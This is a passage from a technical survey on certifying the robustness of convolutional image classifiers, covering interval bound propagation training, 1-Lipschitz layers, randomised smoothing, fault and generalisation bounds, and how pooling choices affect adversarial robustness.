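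For the same filter (2, −1), with inputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 that can each change by up to 0.1, IBP first applies the filter to the original inputs, which gives 0.8 and 0.1. It then applies the absolute weights (2, 1) to the permitted changes, which gives 0.3 for each output. Adding and subtracting 0.3 gives the same ranges as before, 0.5 to 1.1 and −0.2 to 0.4. A ReLU leaves the first range unchanged and changes the second to 0 to 0.4.

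If a pooling window contains two values, IBP applies the pooling function to their lower limits and then to their upper limits.

| Pooling | IBP range | True range |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Average | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.3 to 0.65 |

The bound on the average is loose because IBP does not account for the input that both outputs share. IBP training does not need the linear relaxations of max pooling that cause so much difficulty in verification, but they matter again when a stronger verifier checks the trained network.

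The last layer turns such ranges into a lower bound on each margin, and the training loss uses those bounds in place of the actual margins. The lower limit of the first output is

2x₁ − x₂ − 0.1 × (|2| + |−1|).

The last term grows with the absolute weights, so lowering the loss discourages large weights, much as an explicit l1 penalty would.

IBP ranges widen with depth, and training on the full perturbation size ε from the start is unstable. Training therefore usually begins with a few passes on unaltered images, then raises ε gradually from zero. Alsubaihi, Bibi and colleagues (2019), in *Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Deep Neural Network Training*, instead train on much tighter bounds. These bounds hold only on average over randomly drawn weights, so they can guide training but can't certify the trained network.

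Tighter bounds that are sound don't always help either. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report that training on linear relaxations consistently does worse than IBP, and cite the explanation that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth. The comparison also seems to depend on tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned each method's settings automatically. CROWN-IBP, which adds linear bounds to IBP, then reached a certified accuracy of 60.94% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 55.99% for IBP alone. At 8/255, IBP was slightly ahead, with 35.35% against 34.41%.

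### Mixing attacks with bounds

Pure IBP training makes networks easy to verify but lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. Later methods use a loss somewhere between the attack's lower bound and IBP's upper bound:

- SABR computes interval bounds over a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole permitted region.
- TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.
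- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss under attack and the IBP loss.
- CC-IBP averages the margins first and then computes the loss.

Suppose there are two classes, an attack reduces the margin to 1, and the IBP lower bound on it is −3. With equal weights, CC-IBP averages the two margins to get −1, for which the usual loss log(1 + e^(−margin)) is 1.31. MTL-IBP averages the two losses, 0.31 and 3.05, to get 1.68. The weight on the IBP part is often far below one half. For CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma used a weight of 0.5 at radius 8/255 and 0.01 at 2/255.

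Two methods from 2026 train a student network to imitate a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design. De Palma's CC-Dist extends CC-IBP by penalizing differences between the student's and teacher's inputs to the last layer. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the student to match the teacher's class probabilities even on adversarial examples, and adds the IBP loss.

The certificates come from running branch and bound on the trained network. A low mixed loss does not guarantee robustness, because the mixed loss can be smaller than the true worst-case loss.

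### How much these networks can certify

The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, then certified accuracy under l∞ perturbations, both in percent. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64 × 64 colour images. The first three rows come from the automatic search by Kaulen and colleagues, and Melis and colleagues list the others. SortNet is a 1-Lipschitz design that doesn't use ReLUs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
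|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

The CNN-7 from the 2026 verification competition reaches 66.04% at 2/255, which is slightly higher still. On ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes, De Palma reports average certified accuracies at 1/255 of 14.12% for CC-Dist and 13.56% for CC-IBP.

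Many of the differences in the table are too small to rank the methods. Kaulen and colleagues retrained their networks with different random seeds and found standard deviations of up to 0.5 percentage points. At 8/255, plain IBP is within 0.5 points of the best ReLU network. Researchers also commonly choose their training settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were worse, so published figures are probably somewhat too high.

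For these networks, certified accuracy is close to the limit set by attacks. The next table compares AD-CERT students with their teachers.

| Benchmark | Teacher, unaltered | Teacher, under attack | Student, unaltered | Student, under attack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
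| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 | 33.16 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

At 8/255, the student's true robust accuracy must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%, so a better verifier could raise its certified accuracy by less than one point. The teacher's true robust accuracy could be anywhere up to 41.99%, so the teacher may well be more robust than the student, but nobody can prove it. The student's ordinary accuracy is definitely lower, by almost 20 points.

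Melis and colleagues reported certified accuracy of about zero for the teachers, but they tested only ten images per benchmark. De Palma tested 500 and found certified accuracy of 17.4% for the Tiny ImageNet teacher, so adversarially trained networks are not always impossible to verify.

Melis and colleagues retrained the two teacher-based methods, CC-Dist and AD-CERT, with the same teacher for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. CC-Dist had higher accuracy under attack (69.97% versus 68.38%), but AD-CERT had higher certified accuracy (65.20% versus 59.80%).

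### Strides in place of pooling

The standard network in this research is CNN-7, which has five convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and no pooling layers. For CIFAR-10, its third convolution has a stride of 2, which reduces the feature maps from 32 × 32 to 16 × 16. The other convolutions have a stride of 1. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, doubles the stride of the last convolution for Tiny ImageNet to save computation. The shallower CNN-5 has two convolutions with a stride of 2. The "LeNet-style" network in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) also uses strides, although the classic LeNet has pooling layers.

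Strides suit verifiers because a strided convolution is linear, but the results above don't show whether striding is also the best choice for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues compared networks of different depths and widths, and found that a wider CNN-7 did very well. CNN-5 and CNN-7 differ in both depth and strides, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Isolating the effect of downsampling would require training the same network with max pooling, average pooling and strides, and tuning each version separately.

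### Layers with Lipschitz constant 1

If every layer has an l2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and margin/√2 is a certified radius. The certificate takes a single run of the network and needs no verifier.

Dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant would also give a constant of 1, but would shrink the margin by the same factor and leave the radius unchanged. The network has to learn large margins under the constraint. One common loss subtracts √2·ε from the correct class's score during training, which pushes the network to score the correct class at least that much higher than any other.

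The simplest constraint divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. This works poorly in deep networks because it also shrinks directions that the layer didn't stretch. If a layer scales one direction by 2 and another by ½, dividing by 2 leaves factors of 1 and ¼. After five such layers, the second direction has shrunk by a factor of 1,024.

An orthogonal layer preserves the length of every change. Its matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I. There are several ways to obtain one:

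- **A penalty during training.** Adding the size of WᵀW − I to the loss pushes W towards orthogonality but never quite reaches it, so the constant isn't exactly 1.
- **A formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix.** The Cayley transform takes any matrix θ, forms A = θ − θᵀ, and returns (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. If A has the rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), the result has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation. Training can change θ freely.
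- **An optimiser that moves only between orthogonal matrices.** Each training step follows the curved set of such matrices instead of a straight line.

For a convolution, the program can apply the Cayley transform to the small matrix at each frequency of the Fourier transform. The resulting filter is generally as large as the image, so the layer multiplies in frequency space and transforms the result back.

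AOL (almost-orthogonal layers) replaces exact orthogonality with a rule that takes less computation. It rescales the filter using the row totals of |WᵀW|. For the filter (2, −1), the largest total is 9, so AOL divides the filter by its square root, 3. On four inputs, the rescaled layer has a norm of 0.93.

*Orthogonium* (2026), a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers, reports a slowdown of only about 10% compared with ordinary convolutions on ImageNet.

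The certificate depends on the constant being correct, and power iteration can underestimate it. Brau and colleagues describe a published certifier with similar exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, it reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% on MNIST at an l2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. Gram iteration, a newer method, avoids underestimation by approaching the norm from above.

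### Why ReLU loses gradient norm

The gradient norm of a score is its slope in the steepest direction, and in a 1-Lipschitz network it is at most 1. If there are two classes and the difference between their scores is itself 1-Lipschitz, that difference is a certified radius. The certified radius can equal the true one if the gradient norm of the difference is exactly 1 all the way to the decision boundary. Wherever the gradient norm is smaller, the difference changes more slowly than the distance to the boundary, which makes the certified radius smaller than the true one.

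A ReLU has slope 0 when its input is negative, so it removes part of the gradient. For example, the function |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. A network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the layers before and after the ReLUs both have norm √2. Dividing each of these layers by √2 guarantees that the network is 1-Lipschitz but reduces its output to |x|/2.

MaxMin avoids this loss. It sorts each pair of values, putting the larger one first. To compute |x|, the first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin sorts this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2. The result is |x|, and both linear layers have norm 1. GroupSort does the same with larger groups. Sorting only changes the order of the values, so it preserves the gradient norm.

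ReLU can still work in a 1-Lipschitz network with shortcuts. One such layer computes

x − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀReLU(θx + b),

where ‖θ‖ is the spectral norm. With θ = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, which has the full slope on both sides. According to Brau and colleagues, 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

### Downsampling that keeps the norm

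For the window used earlier, with values 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, the options compare as follows.

| Step | Output | l2 gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 0.9 | 1 |
| Average pooling | 0.4 | ½ |
| Average pooling, doubled | 0.8 | 1 |
| l2-norm pooling | 1.01 | 1 |
| Rearranging the pixels | all four values | 1 for each output |

Average pooling halves the gradient norm, but doubling its output restores the norm without raising the Lipschitz constant above 1. Max pooling keeps the full norm if its windows don't overlap. With 3 × 3 windows and a stride of 2, its Lipschitz constant is 2, so a 1-Lipschitz network has to halve the output, which also halves the gradient, even where no value is the maximum of several windows.

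Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization*, use sorting activations and l2-norm pooling, in which every nonzero value in the window contributes to the gradient. Their scaling of convolutions, as they acknowledge, doesn't give a strict bound, so the stated radii aren't strict certificates for those layers.

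All four kinds of pooling lose information because they turn four values into one. Rearranging the pixels instead keeps all four values of each 2 × 2 window by putting them into separate channels. For example, eight 32 × 32 maps become 32 maps of 16 × 16. This preserves the length of every change to the input but gives the next layer four times as many input channels. A 2 × 2 convolution with stride 2 is equivalent to this rearrangement followed by a 1 × 1 convolution, so it can also preserve the gradient norm if the rows of the 1 × 1 convolution's matrix are orthogonal and have length 1.

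### Certified accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks

The table gives accuracy in percent for two large designs under l2 perturbations, as listed in *LipNeXt* (2026). SLL is a residual design with ReLUs, like the layer above.

| Network and data | Unaltered | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large, CIFAR-10 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL X-Large, CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
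| SLL X-Large, CIFAR-100 | 47.8 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.2 |

The LipNeXt network itself has higher certified accuracy than both on CIFAR-10 except at 108/255, where AOL stays ahead. It therefore certifies more than 64.8% at 36/255 and more than 56.4% at 72/255. It has no learned spatial filters. Each layer mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts feature maps by one position, and mixes the channels back. Mixing and shifting both preserve length.

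These radii can't be compared directly with the l∞ results. An l∞ change of 1.95/255 to a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 norm of at most 108/255, so AOL's last figure also implies 49.0% certified accuracy at an l∞ radius of 1.95/255. Networks trained for l∞ reach about 65% at 2/255, but the l2 certificate also covers much larger changes to a few pixels.

More training data improves certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite gains of up to eight percentage points from adding artificially generated images. They also cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5%, so each further gain of that size requires twice as much additional data as the last.

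The networks in the table differ in size and construction as well as activation, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one choice on certified accuracy. The advantage of MaxMin over ReLU, and of norm-preserving downsampling over ordinary pooling, is clear from the mathematics of a single layer. Measuring either advantage in a whole network would require changing only the activation or downsampling layer and retraining.

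### Attacks confined to a patch

A patch attack can change the pixels in one small square to any values but can't change the rest of the image. Norm-based certificates are a poor fit because the change inside the patch can be huge. A certificate can instead use the limit on how many feature-map positions the patch can reach. If the patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field is r pixels wide, and neighbouring positions are s pixels apart, the patch affects at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ positions along each axis.

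A network with receptive field width r = 9 and stride s = 4 might produce an 8 × 8 map of class scores from a 32 × 32 image. A patch of width p = 4 can then affect at most 3 × 3 = 9 of the 64 positions. Ordinary global average pooling gives no useful certificate, because a single very large score can dominate the average. If the network first clips every score to between 0 and 1, the patch can change each class average by at most 9/64 and the margin between two classes by at most 18/64, or about 0.28, so any prediction with a larger margin is certified. If the receptive field were as wide as the image, the patch could affect all 64 positions and the bound would be useless.

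Masking can replace the upper clip. For each class, the network sets negative scores to zero, removes the 3 × 3 block with the highest total, and adds up the rest. A wrong class can't score more than its unaltered total outside the patch, because the removed block's total is at least as high as that of the block under attack. The correct class keeps at least its total outside both the patch and one other block. If the correct class still wins under these bounds for every possible patch position, the answer is certified. Both methods rely on small receptive fields, which prevent the network from combining distant parts of an object before it assigns scores.

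### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies any architecture, including networks with max pooling, because it uses only the network's answers. It adds Gaussian noise to the image many times and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common classes have probabilities p_A and p_B, the certified l2 radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.32. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. It is also probabilistic, because the program estimates p_A and p_B from a finite number of noisy copies, and greater confidence requires more copies.

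## Weight errors and generalisation error

Besides certificates against changed images, researchers have proved bounds for faults inside the network and for errors on unseen images. They first proved most of these bounds for fully connected layers. The bounds still hold for a convolution written as a full matrix, but they are then much looser than necessary.

### Faulty neurons

In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) treat each neuron as a separate physical part that can break, as on chips modelled on the brain. A crashed neuron outputs 0, and a "Byzantine" neuron outputs any value up to a limit C. In *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) calculate that 50 neurons on a 150-neuron chip can fail in about 2 × 10⁴⁰ combinations, which makes testing every case infeasible.

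Their alternative is a formula called forward error propagation. If f neurons fail in hidden layer l of L, the output changes by at most

f · C · K^(L−l) · w_(L+1) · (product of N·w over the hidden layers after l).

K is the Lipschitz constant of the activation, N is the number of neurons in a layer, and w is the largest absolute weight entering it. The last weight, w_(L+1), belongs to the output. If neurons fail in several layers, the formula adds up the layers' contributions and leaves the faulty neurons out of N.

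One example is a network with two hidden layers of ten sigmoid neurons each, so K = ¼. Its largest weight is 0.5 into the second layer and 0.2 into the output. If one neuron in the first layer crashes, its output changes by at most 1. Each input to the second layer then changes by at most 0.5, and each sigmoid output by at most 0.125. The network's output therefore changes by at most 10 × 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.25.

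The formula is correct if C limits the change in a neuron's output. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui define C as a limit on the output itself, which isn't quite enough. If a neuron outputs −1 instead of 1, the change is 2, even though C is 1.

The same reasoning applies to low-precision arithmetic, where every neuron's output is slightly wrong. If each hidden neuron in the example has a rounding error of up to 0.01, the first layer contributes at most 0.025 to the output error and the second at most 0.02. The original bound assumes activations with a limited output, such as the sigmoid. El Mhamdi and colleagues extend it to ReLUs by giving each layer its own output limit.

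El Mhamdi and Guerraoui argue that convolutional networks tolerate more faults because each neuron has a limited receptive field and the weights repeat. Their only change to the formula is to take the maximum weight w over a single receptive field. But with shared weights, every receptive field has the same maximum, so the bound stays the same.

The main gain comes from the neuron counts. If each neuron in the second layer takes input from only three neighbouring neurons in the first, a crashed first-layer neuron affects at most three of the ten second-layer neurons. The bound then falls from 0.25 to 3 × 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.075.

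### Faults in shared weights

The formula for faulty connections assumes that connections fail independently. This assumption suits a chip with a separate physical part for each connection, but an ordinary chip stores each filter weight once and reuses it, so a single memory fault affects the whole feature map.

The table compares two layers that turn a 28 × 28 image into 784 outputs. The convolution has one 3 × 3 filter and pads the image with a border of zeros. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

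| | Fully connected | Convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 614,656 | 9 |
| Outputs that one wrong weight can change | 1 | up to 784 |
| Largest change in one output if one weight is wrong by δ | δ | δ |
| Largest change in one output if every weight is wrong by up to δ | 784δ | 9δ |

A single faulty weight does more damage in the convolution, but the convolution has far fewer weights that can fail. If each weight fails with the same small probability p, the expected number of output changes is about 7,056p for the convolution and 614,656p for the fully connected layer. The convolution has a clear advantage under rounding, which affects every weight at once.

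Pooling also affects neuron errors and weight errors differently. If one neuron's output is wrong by δ, averaging over a 2 × 2 window reduces the error to δ/4, while max pooling can pass it on in full. An error in a shared weight moves all the outputs in the same direction when the inputs are positive. In an evenly bright region, all four values shift equally, so average pooling does not reduce the error.

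### A margin bound for weight errors

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, bound the effect of weight errors on the margin. Suppose every weight in one layer can change by up to ε, and z is the list of values entering that layer. Each output of the layer can then move by at most ε‖z‖₁. Each later layer multiplies the largest error by at most its largest row sum of absolute weights. If w_i and w_j are the final-layer weights for two classes, the margin between those classes changes by at most

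ε · ‖z‖₁ · (product of the later hidden layers' largest row sums) · ‖w_i − w_j‖₁.

If the errors are in the final layer, the limit is 2ε‖z‖₁. When several layers have errors, the method adds their terms and uses the largest values that z can take. If the margin exceeds the total for every rival class, no permitted weight error can change the answer for that image.

The convolutional version of the theorem covers convolutions followed by fully connected layers, but not pooling. Max pooling would be easy to add, because its l∞ constant is 1.

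The theorem writes each convolution as a full matrix and keeps ‖z‖₁ for the whole layer, although each output reads only one patch. The earlier example shows the cost. The inputs are 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, the filter is (2, −1), and the next layer adds the three outputs after a ReLU. If we treat that sum as the margin and let each filter weight change by up to 0.01, there are three possible limits:

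- The theorem's method gives 0.01 × 2.0 × 3 = 0.06, because the inputs add up to 2.0.
- Counting only the two inputs in each patch gives 0.007 + 0.005 + 0.013 = 0.025.
- The third ReLU stays off, so the true limit is 0.012.

For a 3 × 3 filter on an evenly bright 28 × 28 image, using the whole layer instead of one patch enlarges the bound by a factor of 784/9, or about 87.

Tsai and colleagues also turn their bounds into a training penalty, which they tested on a CIFAR-10 network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. An attack that changed each weight by up to 0.001 reduced the accuracy of a network trained without the penalty from 58.73% to 13.08%. With one setting of the penalty, the attack reduced accuracy only from 42.71% to 38.68%, but accuracy without the attack was 16 points lower than for the network trained without the penalty. These figures come from attacks,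 so they don't show how many images the theorem can certify.

In another test, storing each weight in two bits lowered accuracy by 85 points for an ordinary network and by 29 points for one trained with the penalty. A worst-case bound isn't always necessary for rounding error, because the rounded weights are known and fixed, and a verifier can certify the rounded network directly. Worst-case bounds matter more for unpredictable faults.

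### Error on unseen images

Generalisation bounds limit the error rate on new, unaltered images by using only the training images and the weights. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove one of the best-known examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training images, the error rate on new images is at most

(share of training images with margin at most γ) + O(‖X‖₂ · R · ln W / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)),

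where the O hides constants and some logarithms. W is the largest layer width, and ‖X‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the training images' squared l2 norms. Since ‖X‖₂ grows like √n, the bound shrinks like 1/√n. The quantity R is

R = (Π ρᵢ‖Aᵢ‖) · (Σ (dᵢ/‖Aᵢ‖)^(2/3))^(3/2).

The first bracket is the product of the layers' l2 Lipschitz constants, where ‖Aᵢ‖ is the spectral norm of the weight matrix Aᵢ and ρᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of the activation or pooling after it. The second bracket measures how far the weights are from reference matrices fixed in advance. Each dᵢ is the sum of the l2 norms of the rows of the difference between Aᵢ and its reference matrix.

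Max pooling affects the bound through ρᵢ. Non-overlapping windows leave R unchanged, while 3 × 3 windows with a stride of 2 double it.

The proof replaces the infinite set of possible networks with a finite list, called a cover. Every possible network must give nearly the same outputs on the training images as some network on the list. The proof builds a cover for each layer and uses the Lipschitz constants to bound how much later layers can enlarge the differences between outputs. If the list is short, the networks have little freedom to fit random labels, so a good fit to the training images is better evidence of good performance on new ones.

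Like a Lipschitz certificate, the bound depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz product, but it limits the average error over new images and gives no guarantee for any single image. Predictions do seem more stable when margins are larger. When Bartlett and colleagues added random noise to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the smallest margins, 5.86% of the predictions changed, compared with 0.04% for images with large margins.

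### What the full matrix costs

The spectral norm of a convolution is the same whether we store it as a filter or as a matrix, but dᵢ differs. The filter (2, −1) has an l2 norm of 2.24. Its matrix on four inputs has three rows with that norm, which add up to a dᵢ of 6.71 if the reference matrix is zero. On a 28 × 28 map, dᵢ includes the filter's norm 784 times.

Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues (2019), in *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks*, avoid this by treating every patch of every image as a separate data point for the same filter. Their bound for networks with ReLUs and max pooling improves on the full matrix in three ways:

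- It counts each filter once, however many positions the filter covers.
- It uses the largest norm of a single patch instead of the norm of the whole image.
- It includes the square root of the number of positions left after pooling. Pooling doesn't increase the largest error in a window, so the proof needs to control only the pooled outputs.

Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, keep the norm of the whole image but measure the filter directly. They take the l2 norm across the input channels for each output channel and filter position, then sum these norms. Their framework also covers shortcut connections, so it applies to residual networks.

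We compare the bounds on a first layer with one 3 × 3 filter of nine equal weights and 2 × 2 max pooling. Let the image have 28 × 28 pixels, all equal to 1, and let a be the l2 norm of the filter. The table leaves out edge effects, constants, logarithms and the factors for later layers.

| Bound | Image or patch norm | Filter term | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues, full matrix | 28 | 784a | 21,952a |
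| Graf and colleagues | 28 | 3a | 84a |
| Ledent and colleagues | 3 | 14a | 42a |

The two convolutional bounds are within a factor of 2 of each other, and both are hundreds of times smaller than the full-matrix bound. Graf and colleagues also find that their main terms scale similarly to those of Ledent and colleagues.

Pooling helps in the last row because it reduces the map from 784 positions to 196, which lowers the square root from 28 to 14. A convolution with a stride of 2 would also leave 196 positions. Pooling has no advantage over striding elsewhere in the bound of Ledent and colleagues either. For a pooled layer, the bound uses the largest spectral norm obtainable by keeping one matrix row from each window. A strided convolution with the same filter keeps one particular row from each window, so its norm can't be larger.

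*Generalization Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) instead measures convolutions by the Frobenius norm of their filter weights, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) extends the approach of Ledent and colleagues to weight matrices with low rank, meaning that a few independent directions account for most of what the layer does.

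### Are the bounds below 1?

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 carries no information, and researchers call it vacuous. Bartlett and colleagues use their bound to compare datasets and stages of training, not to guarantee a particular error rate. Graf and colleagues say this kind of analysis typically gives vacuous guarantees.

Counting weights avoids the product of norms, which grows exponentially with depth if each norm is above 1. Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks*, prove that the gap between training and test error is at most about

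√(W · (β + log λ) / n),

times an unstated constant. Here W is the number of trainable weights, β is the total distance of the layers from their starting weights in the spectral norm, and λ limits how fast the loss changes with the network's output. The size of the image doesn't appear. The bound allows pooling layers with an l2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which excludes overlapping max pooling unless the network rescales its output.

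Long and Sedghi compare their bound with the full-matrix one for a network that starts as the identity function and then has 1/k² added to every weight of its k × k filters. With five layers, 16 channels, 3 × 3 filters and 32 × 32 images, their bound is about 960/√n if we set λ to 1 and ignore constants and logarithms. The full-matrix bound is about 2 × 10¹⁰/√n, roughly 20 million times larger. With 50,000 training images, 960/√n is still 4.3, so the convolutional bound is vacuous unless the ignored constant is below about 0.23. This network has only 11,520 weights, far fewer than most image classifiers.

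The gap on real networks can be larger. According to *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* (2023), parameter-counting bounds for convolutional networks are typically several orders of magnitude too large.

Bounds below 1 exist for some networks. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Dziugaite and Roy that obtains them for networks with random weights by optimising the bound directly. Tsai and colleagues call their own bounds non-vacuous, but they mean that the main terms shrink as the training set grows, not that the bounds are below 1.

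### Adversarial versions

An adversarial generalisation bound limits the error rate on new images when an attacker can alter each one. It compares this rate with the error on altered training images. A linear classifier with two classes shows where the extra term comes from. If w is its list of weights, an l∞ change of size ε lowers the margin by up to ε‖w‖₁. If training limits the l2 norm of w to B, then ‖w‖₁ can be as large as B√d for images with d numbers. The bound on the classifier's complexity becomes

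B‖x‖₂/√n + εB√d/√n,

where ‖x‖₂ is the largest image norm. The second term is the cost of robustness. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it is 1.74B/√n. An image with every value at 0.5 has a norm of 27.7, so the extra term adds only about 6% to the first one.

If training limits the l1 norm of w instead, the factor √d disappears from the extra term. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) likewise finds no dependence on dimension when the weights have a bounded l1 norm.

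Deep networks are harder because the worst perturbation has no simple formula. Some earlier work replaced the worst-case loss with an easier one, called a surrogate. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that a bound on the surrogate's complexity doesn't bound the robust generalisation gap, and gives the first bound for deep networks that does.

The main difficulty is constructing the cover. In the ordinary proof, two networks count as similar if they agree on the training images. An attacker would alter those images differently for each network, so the two networks must also agree on the altered images. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and Sun (2024) construct a cover for adversarial examples that is about as precise as the ordinary kind. Their bounds match those of Bartlett and colleagues, so they also contain the product of spectral norms, which grows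 exponentially with depth.

Tsai and colleagues give an explicit extra term for errors in the weights rather than changes to the images. The term is proportional to ε and to the images' l1 norms, which can be up to √d times their l2 norms. It also contains a product of the layers' largest row and column sums, so it too can grow exponentially with depth. They state this result for general weight matrices, and their separate convolutional theorem covers only the margin.

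A bound for general weight matrices can be applied to a convolution by writing the convolution as a full matrix, but each filter then counts once per position again. Ledent and colleagues avoid this repeated counting, but their method doesn't automatically extend to altered images, because their type of cover requires the images to be fixed in advance and an attacker chooses the altered images after seeing the network. Max pooling is less of a problem, since its Lipschitz constant also holds for altered images.

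For a trained network, a separate test set gives a much tighter guarantee than any of these formulas. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average over independent samples is likely to be from the true average. With 10,000 test images, the measured accuracy is within 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95% confidence. This holds for both ordinary and certified accuracy, and for any architecture or kind of pooling. The CNN-7 from the 2026 verification competition had a measured certified accuracy of 66.04%, so with the same confidence, its certified accuracy on new images from the same source is between about 64.7% and 67.4%. The guarantee fails if researchers used the test images to choose the network or its training settings.

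## Pooling and activation choices under attack

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so any comparison of pooling layers by this measure depends on how strong the attack is.

The weakest attack in common use is FGSM, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that should raise the loss. PGD takes many smaller steps and can lower accuracy much further. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) reports both attacks on an 18-layer residual network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy was 34.08% under FGSM with l∞ changes of 8/255, but only 7.15% under PGD with changes an eighth of that size.

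### Average pooling and the size of gradients

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) give the main theoretical argument for average pooling in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. An l∞ attack of small size ε raises the loss by about ε times the l1 norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the pixels. They call this first-order vulnerability because it ignores the curvature of the loss.

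They estimate the gradient for a network with random weights, as it is just before training. The usual starting weights have mean zero and an average square of 2/m, where m is the number of inputs to a neuron. The proof also assumes that weights in different layers are independent and that each ReLU blocks the gradient half the time, whatever the weights are. Carrying a squared gradient back through one neuron and adding up over its m inputs then multiplies it, on average, by

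m × (2/m) × ½ = 1.

A convolution preserves the l2 norm of the gradient on average, with or without a stride. For an image with d numbers, each entry of the gradient is about 1/√d in magnitude, so the l1 norm is about √d. Doubling an image's width and height therefore doubles the first-order vulnerability.

Average pooling is an exception because its weights are fixed at 1/a for a window of a values. The factor becomes a × (1/a²) = 1/a. This factor applies to the squared l2 norm of the gradient, so each 2 × 2 average-pooling layer with non-overlapping windows halves the norm, and three such layers divide it by eight. The theorem doesn't cover max pooling, but a max-pooling layer passes the whole gradient to one value in each window, so it doesn't reduce the norm comparably.

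If average pooling alone reduces each channel to one value, the l1 norm no longer depends on d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that such a network would be completely robust, but their argument shows only that its vulnerability would not grow with image size.

The prediction was tested on CIFAR-10 networks with six convolutions of 64 channels each. After every second convolution, the networks halved the width and height of their feature maps by average pooling, max pooling or a stride, with 20 networks trained for each method. All three kinds had similar accuracy on unaltered images, but those with average pooling were the most robust. The results appear only as a graph, and the description of the test doesn't name the attack, though other experiments in the same work use PGD.

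The advantage was smaller than the theorem predicts. After training, the gradients of the average-pooling networks were about ten times as large as at the start, which didn't happen in the strided networks. This growth could cancel most of an eightfold advantage, and it fits the earlier point that training can undo the effect of averaging by enlarging the weights.

### Average or max pooling before the classifier

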